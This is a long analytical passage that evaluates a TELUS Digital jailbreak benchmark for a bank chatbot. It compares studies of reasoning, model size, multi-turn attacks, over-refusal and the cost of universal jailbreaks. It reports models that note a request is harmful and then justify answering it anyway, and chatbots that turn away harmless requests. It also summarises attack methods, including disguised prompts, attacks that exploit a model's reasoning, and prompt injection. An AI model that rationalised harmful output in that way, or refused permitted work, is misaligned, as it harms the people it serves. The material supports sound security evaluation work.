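Earlier methods used written rules only to label answers as good or bad, so a model had to learn the rules from many labeled examples. OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and leading models from Anthropic and Google, and refused fewer harmless questions. But o1 differed from GPT-4o in both its reasoning and its safety training, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

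The method also trains a model on OpenAI's rules, not those in a bank's system prompt. A model trained this way may also check the bank's rules, but the training does not guarantee it.

### What else differs between the two groups

Reasoning models tend to be newer and larger than other models, and many come from developers that invest heavily in safety. Qwen 2.5 7B, which had the worst score in the benchmark, is small and old and does not reason. Its score worsens the average for models without reasoning, but the cause could be its size, its age or its lack of reasoning.

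A rough calculation shows how much one developer could matter. Suppose 17 of the 34 models are reasoning models (an invented number) and they include the five Claude models that scored below 5%. If those five averaged 3%, the average for the other 12 reasoning models would be:

(17 × 19.9% − 5 × 3%) ÷ 12 ≈ 27%

Leaving out Anthropic's five models would then shrink the gap from 35 points to about 28. The models' size and release date could explain part of the remaining gap.

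Giskard's *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (2025) found that reasoning models were better at resisting harmful requests presented as legitimate work, but not statistically better overall. Giskard, which tests AI systems, points out that developers had also changed their training between generations, so reasoning may not account for all of the improvements. Resistance to jailbreaks also varied widely by developer. Every Anthropic model resisted more than 75% of them, while every Google model except Gemini 3 Pro resisted fewer than half. Mistral's reasoning models did worse than its ordinary ones on harmful advice, which suggests that reasoning doesn't always help.

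#### Reasoning models at both ends of a ranking

Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard, as of September 2025, shows how much reasoning models can differ. Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI models, had experts write 500 attacks involving weapons, terrorism and crime. Each attack comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the reply contains particular harmful information. Three judge models answer these questions, and the reply's score is the percentage of questions that get a majority of yes answers. The leaderboard gives each tested model's average score over all the attacks, and lower is better.

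DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had the worst score, 74.39. This means that the judges answered yes to about 74% of the questions on an average attack, not that 74% of the attacks succeeded. Google's reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro was third from last at 61.68. But OpenAI's o3 and o1, also reasoning models, were among the best at 16.01 and 19.38.

The table shows average scores for the 26 entries named in the ranking, with the number of entries in brackets. A Claude model counts as reasoning only where Scale AI labels it "thinking". Google's two reasoning entries are versions of the same model.

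| Developer | Reasoning | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21.7 (4) | 51.9 (4) |
| Anthropic | 21.4 (2) | 26.7 (5) |
| Google | 58.3 (2) | 52.2 (2) |
| All developers | 35.6 (9) | 41.6 (17) |

Reasoning models were only six points better on average, and their scores ranged over 58 points. The 30-point difference between OpenAI's reasoning and non-reasoning models is what one would expect if deliberative alignment works. Age does not explain it, because GPT-4.1, which does not reason, came out in the same month as o3 and scored 53.02. Google's reasoning model did worse than its older models without reasoning.

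Google's later models did much better. On Scale AI's current leaderboard, four Gemini 4 models score between 14 and 20. Gemini 2.5 Pro could already reason, so reasoning alone cannot explain the improvement. Better training could explain it, and so could better filters, because Scale AI gives a score of zero to any attack that a provider blocks before it reaches the model.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

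A better test is to attack one model twice, with reasoning switched on and then off. The size, developer and release date stay the same, so they cannot explain a difference in the results.

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study of closed models, tested xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off and on. Turning reasoning on cut the model's multi-turn ASR from 88.30% to 43.47%, a drop of 44.83 points. The single-turn ASR fell much less, from 34.15% to 23.98%. If TELUS Digital used only single-turn attacks, its 35-point gap is better compared with this drop of about ten points.

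Chance is a very unlikely explanation for the multi-turn result. Conley and Chang made an average of about 466 multi-turn attacks on each model, in roughly 97 conversations. Attacks in one conversation are not independent, so a cautious estimate counts only the conversations. The margin of error for the drop is then about 12 points:

1.96 × √((0.883 × 0.117 + 0.435 × 0.565) ÷ 97) ≈ 0.12

The result shows that a single setting can greatly change how easily attackers exploit a model, but not how much reasoning helps other models. Conley and Chang call their design comparative, not causal. Because Grok is closed, outsiders cannot check whether xAI uses the same parameters and filters for both settings. Conley and Chang also tested the models without the system prompt that a bank would add. Grok was still not safe with reasoning on, since more than two in five multi-turn attacks worked.

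#### More pairs

In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) tested many more models, 34 in all, in ten simulated applications. One application was an investment adviser, which is closer to TELUS Digital's bank than Cisco's test is. The researchers, from the security company Lakera and the UK AI Security Institute among others, collected 194,331 attacks from people playing a hacking game and used 210 of the most effective. They scored most replies with fixed rules, based on how much of the attacker's goal each reply achieved, so the results depend little on how a judge treats replies that refuse but still engage.

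Most models that could run with or without reasoning were more secure with it on. The exceptions were two very small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano. Longer reasoning did not necessarily make a model more secure. GPT-5 nano averaged 3,656 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning per request, the most of any model with a reported count, but was less secure with reasoning on than off. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged only 447 and was one of the more secure models.

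Bazinska and colleagues note that their finding contradicts the conclusions of *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which came from a public contest to attack AI agents on Gray Swan's platform.

The Fortress leaderboard also lists two models both with and without reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 6.31 points better with reasoning, more than the published margins of error can explain. Claude Opus 4 scored 2.85 points better, which could be chance. Neither model achieved this by refusing much more, since Sonnet's refusal rate on harmless requests rose only from 5.04% to 5.24% and Opus's fell slightly.

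Alibaba's open Qwen3 models give the opposite result. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sent them 2,000 harmful requests from a collection of jailbreak prompts. All three sizes they tested gave more harmful answers with reasoning on.

The table compares these results with those for Grok and Claude. Scale AI's figures are Fortress scores, and the others are percentages of successful attacks or harmful answers, so only the direction and rough size of the changes are comparable.

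| Model | Test | Off | On | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Conley and Chang, multi-turn | 88.30 | 43.47 | −44.83 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Conley and Chang, single-turn | 34.15 | 23.98 | −10.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Scale AI | 24.37 | 18.06 | −6.31 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Scale AI | 27.61 | 24.76 | −2.85 |
| Qwen3 8B | Mao and colleagues | 35.4 | 41.4 | +6.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | Mao and colleagues | 32.3 | 35.6 | +3.3 |
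| Qwen3 32B | Mao and colleagues | 30.9 | 41.5 | +10.6 |

Apart from Grok's multi-turn result, every change in the table is far smaller than 35 points. If these models are typical, reasoning explains only part of TELUS Digital's gap, and differences in size, age and safety training explain the rest. Seven rows from three developers are too few to be sure.

Other studies had mixed results. *The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2025) tested nine models and found that attacks worked more often with reasoning in almost every comparison. Some of those comparisons were between different models, but the Qwen3 results compare the same model with and without reasoning. *SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reported that reasoning made mid-sized models safer but led larger ones to give more usable harmful information. It used a different set of 1,128 harmful requests and scored the reasoning as well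 as the final answer, which may be why its results for mid-sized models disagree with those of Mao and colleagues.

Much of the evidence against reasoning therefore comes from Qwen3. Alibaba may have trained these models to reason well about problems but not enough to reason about safety. The studies also measured different risks, both of which a bank's chatbot faces. Mao and colleagues measured harmful content, while Bazinska and colleagues measured whether attackers could take over an application.

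### How reasoning can make things worse

Mao and colleagues examined the models' reasoning and found that, in nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, it identified the request as harmful and then justified answering anyway. For DeepSeek R1 the share was 93.7%. The most common justification was that adding a warning would be enough. In many other cases it was that the user had an innocent purpose, such as education. A model that replies without reasoning first has less opportunity to produce such justifications.

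Models therefore seem to fail more often at the final check than at recognising the attack. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) adds some support for this. Gemini, Claude and GPT models judged whether a prompt was an attack, and none did better with reasoning on. The researchers allowed only a little reasoning, so more might have helped. But if reasoning hardly improves recognition, its benefit must come mainly from what the model does after recognising an attack.

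Whether reasoning makes a model harder to exploit depends on its training and instructions. Yang found that attacks were much less successful when a model was steered to begin its reasoning with a safety check. This fits the idea behind deliberative alignment, that a model needs to learn what to reason about.

Some attacks also exploit the reasoning itself. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Anthropic, Oxford and Stanford tested an attack of this kind that succeeded more than 80% of the time in some tests, including against major commercial models. TELUS Digital used a fixed set of attacks that was not tailored to the weaknesses of reasoning models, but an attacker who knows that a bank's chatbot reasons could choose a method that exploits its reasoning.

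Whether reasoning makes a model harder to exploit can depend heavily on the attack method. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) compared three reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models and found average ASRs of 42.51% for the reasoning models and 45.53% for the others. Some individual methods showed much larger differences. Against DeepSeek's models, one kind of attack raised the ASR from 3.7% without reasoning to 81.5% with it, while another fell from 37.2% to zero. The comparison is less controlled than turning reasoning on and off in a single model, since the two Llama models differ in size and come from different developers. Still, the average clearly depends on which methods the testers include. If TELUS Digital also published its results by method, buyers would have a better idea of how far the gap it found extends.

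Reasoning does not fully protect a model in long conversations, either. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine leading reasoning models under pressure over several turns. Most did significantly better than ordinary models, but misleading suggestions worked on all of them. Half the failures came from models doubting themselves or giving in to social pressure.

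For a bank, guardrails may matter more than the reasoning setting. VentureBeat reported results that Anthropic published in May 2026 for Claude Opus 4.8 working as an agent in a web browser. With reasoning on and no added safeguards, attackers hijacked it in 31.5% of attempts. Safeguards cut that rate to 0.5% with reasoning on and to zero with reasoning off. The difference between those two rates is too small to show that reasoning made the model easier to hijack, but with safeguards in place, reasoning could have improved the rate very little.

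## Whether small models are vulnerable because they are small

Reasoning takes extra time and computing power, so a company that wants a cheap, fast chatbot may choose a small model instead. In the benchmark, attacks succeeded 86% of the time against models with ten billion parameters or fewer, and TELUS Digital warns that companies choosing them for cost or speed are taking a real security risk. The link between small size and vulnerability was clearest among open models. But TELUS Digital adds that size alone does not guarantee safety, and points to the wide range of OpenAI's scores.

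It is unclear which closed models, if any, TELUS Digital counted as small, but the published scores give a clue. If 86% is the average for the small models, few of them can have scored much lower, because the highest attack success rate (ASR) in the whole benchmark was 92.9%. A group that included OpenAI's worst model, at 65.7%, would need at least three others at about the maximum:

(65.7% + 3 × 92.9%) ÷ 4 ≈ 86%

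Every Claude and Gemini model scored below 58%, so the small group is even less likely to include one of those. It therefore probably contains few models, if any, from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, although all three sell cheaper versions of their flagships. A bank considering one of those cheaper versions can learn little from the 86% figure.

### What could make a small model weaker

A small model may be too small to recognise a disguised request. If so, it should refuse plain requests about as reliably as a large model and fail mainly when the wording is deceptive. It may instead be bad at following its system prompt, in which case it should do worst on rules that only the bank imposes, such as the ban on share tips.

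Developers may also give small models less safety training. Such models would fail even on plain requests, and better training would make them safer at the same size. Finally, the small models in a test may be old, or budget versions that their developers neglected. Large models of the same age would then do about as badly, and newer budget models would do better.

But a small model can also be too weak to follow a complicated attack or produce what the attacker wants, which lowers its ASR without making it better at refusing.

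### The same family at different sizes

Comparing models within a family removes many of the differences other than size. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) sent twelve models 400 harmful requests each, first in plain words and then inside published jailbreak prompts. The table gives the attack success rates for eight of them.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Plain requests | Disguised requests |
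|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 | 11.8% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 8.8% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 | 1.8% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 16.0% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 10.6% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 | 3.4% | 17.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 | 4.8% | 25.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 | 6.0% | 41.0% |

Qwen 2.5 7B came last in TELUS Digital's benchmark. The 72-billion-parameter version belongs to the same generation but had a quarter of the 7B model's attack success rate on disguised requests, so age cannot be the whole reason for the 7B model's result. Age does not explain the Llama results either, since the two small Llama models are from the newer generation.

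The results also bear on whether disguise is especially hard for small models to see through. Disguising the requests raised the ASR by 42 percentage points for the 7-billion Qwen and by only 11 for the 72-billion one. However, the smaller model was already failing more often on plain requests. Pal therefore compares the odds of success, which are the successes divided by the failures:

7 billion: from 8.8 ÷ 91.2 ≈ 0.096 to 51.2 ÷ 48.8 ≈ 1.05, about 11 times higher

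72 billion: from 1.8 ÷ 98.2 ≈ 0.018 to 12.6 ÷ 87.4 ≈ 0.144, about 8 times higher

Across the twelve models, disguising a request multiplied the odds of an attack succeeding by between 6 and 18. The average effect was slightly larger for small models, but the difference almost disappeared when Pal assumed a modest rate of judging errors. Small models therefore seem to be more vulnerable to plain requests, while disguise raises the odds by a similar factor for small and large models. That fits a lack of safety training better than a particular difficulty recognizing disguised requests, though limited capacity could also make a model misjudge plain ones. A bank would still care about the percentage points, because they determine how many attacks get through.

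Pal ran most of the small models in compressed form on a single graphics card and reached the large ones through hosted services, so size is not the only difference between them. Compression probably did not make the small models more vulnerable, since Wang, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* that it slightly lowered the ASRs of small Qwen2.5 models. The hosted services could still have affected the results, and Pal did not test for this by running any model both ways.

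Phi-3.5-mini and Mixtral do not fit the trend. Phi's attack success rate was less than half that of the slightly smaller Llama, although that difference depends on how the judge treats incoherent replies. Mixtral did much worse than the 70-billion-parameter models, perhaps partly because it uses only about 13 billion of its parameters at a time.

### Cheaper versions of closed models

The names of closed models are a rough guide to their relative size. Conley and Chang included several families in their study for Cisco.

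| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | about 9.6% | 12.18% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | about 9.6% | 12.61% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

The single-turn figures for Mini and Nano are estimates. A blog post, *cisco llm security leaderboard*, reports combined scores of 89.1 and 88.9 out of 100, which weight single-turn and multi-turn resistance equally. For Mini, the single-turn ASR is then:

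2 × (100 − 89.1) − 12.18 ≈ 9.6

OpenAI's flagship resisted single-turn attacks better than its cheaper versions but failed about twice as often in multi-turn conversations. This 12.5-point difference is slightly larger than chance would be likely to produce, even on a cautious estimate that counts only the conversations. If TELUS Digital used only single-turn attacks, its test would have favoured the flagship.

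Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, a budget model, had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of all 15 models in the study, at 7.89%, but a third of the single-turn attacks on it worked. Its predecessor, Nova Lite, did far worse on both tests, so a newer budget model can be much safer than an older one. Better training is a likely reason, but Amazon may also have made the model larger.

Anthropic's cheaper models did about as well as its flagship. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 had multi-turn attack success rates of 13.53%, 12.97% and 11.16%, and differences that small could be chance. Bazinska and colleagues tested 34 models in simulated applications and found Haiku 4.5 the most secure. They also compared sizes within six model families and found that larger models had no significant advantage with reasoning off. With reasoning on, larger models did modestly better, mostly because the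 smallest versions did badly.

These results weaken the idea that budget models are neglected. They are much weaker evidence about TELUS Digital's ten-billion-parameter limit, because most of the closed models' sizes are unknown and some of the open models in those six families are well above the limit.

### When larger models do worse

Wang and colleagues tested 59 open models with at most five billion parameters, all of which TELUS Digital would call small. Average ASRs ranged from 20.1% for a Gemma model with 270 million parameters to 68.0% for a StableLM model with 1.6 billion. The correlation between size and average ASR was only +0.11, on a scale from −1 to +1. "Small" is therefore too broad a category to predict how well a particular model will resist attack. There could still be a large gap between small and large models, because the correlation covers only small ones.

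*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found an equally wide gap between two models of nearly the same size. Attacks worked 17.2% of the time against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 62.0% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter Mistral.

In Wang and colleagues' study, models with more general knowledge were better at refusing plain harmful requests but more vulnerable to an attack that built up over several turns. The weakest models often lost track of what the attacker wanted and gave irrelevant replies. The same weakness may explain why multi-turn attacks had a low success rate against the one-billion-parameter Gemma in Chang and colleagues' tests. A model that cannot follow a long attack would probably also struggle to follow a customer's long complaint.

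Larger models can also be more vulnerable than smaller ones when their training neglects safety. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) reported that one automated attack succeeded 33.44% of the time against a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 55.31% against a 32-billion one. Both were DeepSeek's distilled models, which learned from the outputs of a larger model. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern with plain requests, which worked 27.1% of the time on the 1.5-billion distilled model and 51.4% on the 7-billion one. They suspect that the training data contained too few safety examples.

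In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), the smallest model in each family resisted attack best, but the paper covers only one kind of attack on reasoning models.

#### How size and safety training work together

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to reconcile these findings. The researchers first attacked models that had been trained on simple tasks, such as spotting spam, and had no safety training. Larger models often resisted better, but not always. On the spam task, one model did worse than another despite having more than 50 times as many parameters.

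The safety-trained Qwen2.5 models, by contrast, resisted attacks steadily better as they grew from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Even before any attack, the smallest refused only about 56% of harmful requests, while the largest refused 98%.

Howe and colleagues also trained models on examples of attacks. Larger models improved more from each example, although training them took more computing power. If a developer gives every model in a family the same safety examples, the small ones will probably end up less safe. Size would then matter mainly because it helps a model learn from safety training. This would explain both Pal's results and the poor results of large models that had little safety training.

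Better training can make up for small size, at least on some tests. In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model had an average ASR of 28.9%, while two models of the same size whose training included reasoning about safety averaged 6.7% and 1.6%. ASR does not measure whether those two models also refuse more harmless requests, which a bank would need to know.

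*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) used language models as attackers and found that the gap in ability between attacker and target predicted how often attacks succeeded. TELUS Digital used the same attacks on all 34 models, so the gap was widest for the least capable models. As criminals use better models to write attacks, a bank's large model may lose some of its advantage unless the bank replaces it with a more capable one.

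### Whether small models ignore their instructions

There is less direct evidence about system prompts. Wang and colleagues added safety reminders to the system prompt and the user's message, which reduced the attack success rate by at most 16% for any type of attack. The reminders helped model families that were already fairly resistant, but did little for the weakest, and one family got slightly worse. Some models produced a statement that they should answer safely and then gave the harmful answer anyway.

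However, larger models can also have this problem. *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* tested a system prompt rule against letting planted text override a safety notice's official codes. The rule fully protected five commercial models from attacks written after it was finalized, but two open models remained partly exposed. Those two have 20 billion and 27 billion parameters, which is too large to count as small.

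TELUS Digital could investigate this with its existing data. If small models do worse mainly because they are bad at following the bank's instructions, their disadvantage should be greatest for unauthorised advice and smaller for subjects such as terrorism, where refusals come largely from the developer's training.

### How much guardrails can help

A company that saves money with a small model may have to spend some of it on protection. Suppose it wants to bring an ASR of 86% down to 5%. Its guardrails would have to stop about 94% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed:

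1 − (5 ÷ 86) ≈ 94%

Most of the simple defences that Wang and colleagues tested left small models vulnerable. Llama Guard 3-1B, a small Meta model that screens prompts, cut the attack success rate (ASR) by about half for most types of attack, but by only 2% for one of them. Halving an ASR of 86% would still leave it at 43%, which is in TELUS Digital's highest risk band. Retraining three of the weaker models on examples of attacks worked better, cutting their average ASR from 58% to 10%, but it gave almost no protection against multi-turn attacks.

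TELUS Digital warns that adaptive attacks get past more than 90% of published defences. Its claim that guardrails can dramatically reduce risk is therefore less reassuring, at least for filters that an attacker can study and test.

Fixed rules outside the model can do better when the task is narrow enough. In the aviation study, a program worked out the minimum danger level from each notice's code and added it to the model's prompt. One of the two open models then understated the danger in none of 40 attacked cases, and the other did so in two. Similarly, a bank could have ordinary software check a customer's identity before the chatbot can retrieve account details, so a successful attack on the model would not be enough to expose them.

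*SecureGARD* (2026) tested a more general layer of rules for AI agents. No attacks succeeded against agents running on any of the five models tested, but the agents completed between 23.4% and 61.4% of legitimate tasks, depending on the model. Guardrails may therefore make a weak model as hard to exploit as a strong one without making it as useful.

A company that mainly wants to save money may do better with a recent budget model from a provider with a good safety record than with a very small open model. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, is cheaper than a flagship model but resists attacks about as well. A clinic that must run its chatbot on a modest computer has fewer options, but small models differ enough that testing several is worthwhile. The clinic can also limit the damage from an attack by giving the chatbot no access to patients' records.

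## How much one attack success rate says about safety

The model with the lowest attack success rate (ASR) is not necessarily the safest choice for a bank, because ASR measures something narrower than safety. In this benchmark, it measures how often 750 particular attacks got a model to break its rules while it played a bank's assistant, according to one automated judge. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), a study of seven models, calls safety "inherently multidimensional" because it depends on the language, the type of input and the way of testing.

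TELUS Digital could fairly answer that every test has to be narrow. But the bank needs to know whether models that do well on this test also do well with different attacks, settings or judges.

### Single messages and longer conversations

TELUS Digital very probably used single-turn attacks, although it does not say so in its public summaries. Fortify can also attack over several turns (TELUS Digital, 2026), but the version of the benchmark that customers run on their own chatbots sends stored prompts and scores the response to each. TELUS Digital says this version uses the same attack set, judge and method as the test of the 34 models. Also, an attack that adapts to a model's replies could not be identical for every model.

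For their Cisco study of closed models, Conley and Chang sent 2,006 single-turn prompts to each of 15 models, 30,090 in all. They also made 6,986 multi-turn attacks. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
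| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |

A bank that looked only at results for single messages would choose GPT-5.4 over Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which failed 12 times as often. But in longer conversations, GPT-5.4 failed three times as often as Nova 2 Lite. Conley and Chang recommend that a company review a model by hand if its failure rates for single messages and longer conversations differ by more than 15 percentage points, as they did for eight of the 15 models.

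The study does not explain why the Nova models did better in conversations. Those models may lose track of a long attack, as some very small models do. Differences in the tests' content may also contribute. Single-turn attacks worked best on hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, while the multi-turn categories included murder, bomb threats and attempts to extract a system prompt. A model that refuses requests about bombs more reliably than requests for profanity would do worse on the single-turn test regardless of conversation length. Subject matter clearly made a difference, since multi-turn ASRs ranged from 3.70% for bomb threats to 61.33% for murder. The study is therefore good evidence that the two tests rank models differently, but weaker evidence that the number of turns is the cause.

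Single-turn scores were still informative for some models. All five Claude models had single-turn ASRs below 4%, and none exceeded 16.20% in conversations. A high single-turn ASR is much more conclusive than a low one, because it means that an attacker often needs only one message, regardless of how the model does in longer conversations.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the lowest attack success rate (ASR) in TELUS Digital's benchmark, at 1.3%. Conley and Chang measured a multi-turn ASR of 13.36% for Sonnet 4.6. They did not test Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, had a multi-turn ASR of 73.35%. Google may have corrected the weakness in the newer version, but a bank could not tell whether it had from the two models' identical TELUS scores.

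Single-turn testing may also understate the difference between open and closed models. Conley and Chang's figures for the 15 closed models average about 19% ASR for single-turn attacks and 28% for multi-turn ones. In Cisco's earlier study of eight open models, by Chang and colleagues, the averages were 13.1% and 64.2%. The closed models were newer and Cisco had changed its prompts, so the levels are not strictly comparable. Even so, the open models' average rose almost fivefold from single-turn to multi-turn attacks, while the closed models' average rose by about half. If the same pattern holds for the 34 models, the gap between open and closed models would be wider in long conversations than in TELUS Digital's averages.

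Conley and Chang did not test finished products, which may have extra filters. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) included such products when it tried 420 multi-turn attacks, in English and French, on systems from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. About 35% succeeded. For OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the centre tested both the model and the public chat service with its filters, so the combined figure does not show how much the filters helped. But it suggests that long conversations remain a problem for products with millions of users.

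### A model that refuses everything

A chatbot that refused every request would have an ASR of 0%, so Artificial Analysis also gives credit in its Safety Index for answering harmless requests, which concern the same kinds of harm as the harmful ones. The index combines five tests, one of which checks whether models still refuse when common attack techniques are used.

Suppose refusals, which the index weights more heavily, count double in an ordinary average (an invented weight). One chatbot refuses everything. Another refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 95% of harmless ones. Their scores are:

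Refuses everything: (2 × 100 + 0) ÷ 3 ≈ 67

Refuses selectively: (2 × 90 + 95) ÷ 3 ≈ 92

The selective chatbot is clearly better for a bank. But if TELUS Digital used the harmful requests as its attacks and counted every reply other than a refusal as a failure, the useless chatbot would have an ASR of 0% and the selective one 10%.

The best defense of TELUS Digital's benchmark is that leading models do not seem to achieve low ASRs by refusing harmless requests. In the HELM scores that the Future of Life Institute (2025) collected, GPT-5 did far better than Grok 4 on HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, yet both scored 0.97 on XSTest, which checks whether they also refuse harmless ones.

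XSTest is now too easy to reveal small differences between models. According to Stanford AIMS, it has 450 prompts, some harmless but alarmingly worded and others unsafe, and models answer them without a system prompt. A bank's chatbot with a list of forbidden topics has many more opportunities to over-refuse. For example, if it must not give investment advice, it may refuse to explain what a savings bond is.

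Harder or broader tests do find over-refusal. Claude Sonnet 4 refused about 5% of harmless requests in Scale AI's test. In a self-published study, Naik (2026), an individual researcher, ran 26,500 tests on seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He recorded 1,269 successful attacks and 422 refusals of harmless requests. An attack success rate would leave out all 422 refusals, though that count depends on how many harmless requests he included.

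Even a small increase in over-refusal can outweigh a large improvement in ASR. Suppose the bank's chatbot receives 10,000 messages a day and ten of them are attacks. Replacing a model that has an ASR of 5% with one that has an ASR of 1% prevents 0.4 successful attacks a day:

10 × (5% − 1%) = 0.4

If the new model also refuses an additional 1% of harmless messages, it turns away about 100 more customers a day, or 250 for each attack it prevents. That may be worthwhile if the attacks expose other people's accounts, but not if they only produce stock tips.

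The Safety Index is a better guide to this choice than an attack success rate, although providers' filters can raise the closed models' scores. Artificial Analysis also ranks the open models separately. That ranking is more useful to a bank that has already decided to run a model on its own machines, because all the models in it were tested without filters.

### What it costs to break a model

An attack success rate (ASR) is an average over many attacks, but an attacker may need only one that works reliably. FAR.AI therefore estimates how much it would cost to find such an attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* explains that FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts, built a toolkit that recombines those parts automatically, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four closed models. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters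 of the harmful requests in a subject area, such as biology.

Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to break. An attacker would need about $58 to find a jailbreak that worked in every area FAR.AI tested, and $24 to find one for cyberattacks alone. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak with its toolkit would cost more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which withstood every attack.

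Gemini 3.1 Pro, which cost less than $300 to break, had an ASR of just 1.3% in TELUS Digital's benchmark, but both results can be correct. In a simplified version of the calculation, the expected cost of finding a universal jailbreak is:

cost of trying one attack ÷ share of attacks that are universal

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one attack in 1,000 is universal, the other 999 never work, and each attempt costs 20 cents. An attacker would expect to spend $200 to find the universal attack, yet the model's ASR would be 0.1%, far lower than that of any model in the benchmark. FAR.AI and TELUS Digital also tested different subjects. FAR.AI asked for help with weapons and cyberattacks, while TELUS Digital's attacks included matters such as privacy and unauthorised advice.

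The number of attempts is another way to measure effort. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), which describes a public contest to attack an email assistant, points out that two defences with the same attack success rate differ in practice if one takes many more attempts to beat. Teams that got past a text classifier made an average of 89 submissions before their first success. The average was 506 against a language model acting as a judge. The number of submissions varied enormously between teams, and both averages leave out the teams that never succeeded.

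Cost estimates have weaknesses too. FAR.AI cautions that its figures apply to someone using its toolkit and are not market prices. They are also based on an attacker who makes little effort, and an expert could find around ten times as many universal jailbreaks in some models. Once anyone publishes a working jailbreak, other attackers can use it for free until the provider blocks it. An organised gang may also find $14,000 much easier to afford than a lone amateur would.

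The more useful measure depends on whom the bank expects to face. The ASR is a reasonable guide for customers who try a few tricks they saw online, but the cost of finding a weakness matters more for someone who stands to gain thousands of dollars from a single one. FAR.AI also worries about attackers who switch to another model when the first one refuses. Nobody attacking the bank's chatbot can do that, but someone who wants help writing a computer virus can. The average model's resistance does little to stop them if they can reach one that is both capable and easy to break.

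For an open model, which FAR.AI's ranking did not include, the price might simply be the cost of removing its refusals through fine-tuning.

### What outsiders cannot check

The top of TELUS Digital's ranking depends heavily on the accuracy of its judge. Suppose the judge catches every real failure but also wrongly fails 1% of safe replies. A model that really fails 0.3% of the time would then get an ASR of 1.3%:

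0.3% + 99.7% × 1% ≈ 1.3%

That equals the best score in the benchmark, and most of it would come from the judge's mistakes. The same error rate would add less than a tenth of a point to the worst model's score of 92.9%. The judge could therefore be accurate enough to separate strong models from weak ones but not to rank the ten models that scored below 5%. The rule that fails a model for refusing a request and then engaging with it adds to this uncertainty.

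Fortify sometimes raises false alarms. TELUS Digital says the team behind TELUS's annual-report chatbot checked the failures left after the third round of tests and found that none was "actually compromising". The team was not neutral, because it wanted to launch the chatbot. Fortify was using its ordinary judge in these tests.

Outsiders cannot repeat this exercise for the 34 models without the attacks and the replies. TELUS Digital has a good reason not to publish all 750 attacks, because developers could train their models to refuse those exact prompts and improve their scores without making the models safer. FAR.AI also keeps some of its attacks secret. But secrecy protects the benchmark only partly, because anyone who tests a closed model through its provider's service has to send the provider every prompt, and customers can now run the same attack set on their own chatbots.

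TELUS Digital could reveal more without exposing the attacks it still uses. It could publish how often the judge agrees with human reviewers, along with a small sample of attacks and replies, and then retire those attacks from the benchmark. XSTest is much more open. Stanford AIMS releases the models' responses to individual prompts, and in the original study, two people and a GPT-4 judge labeled the replies.

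Developers have become more secretive, which makes outside tests more valuable. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025 (Stanford HAI, 2026). Developers disclose especially little about training data and about what happens after release. A buyer who cannot see how a model was trained has to judge it by its behaviour, and TELUS Digital has at least tested many models in the same way.

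#### One role for every model

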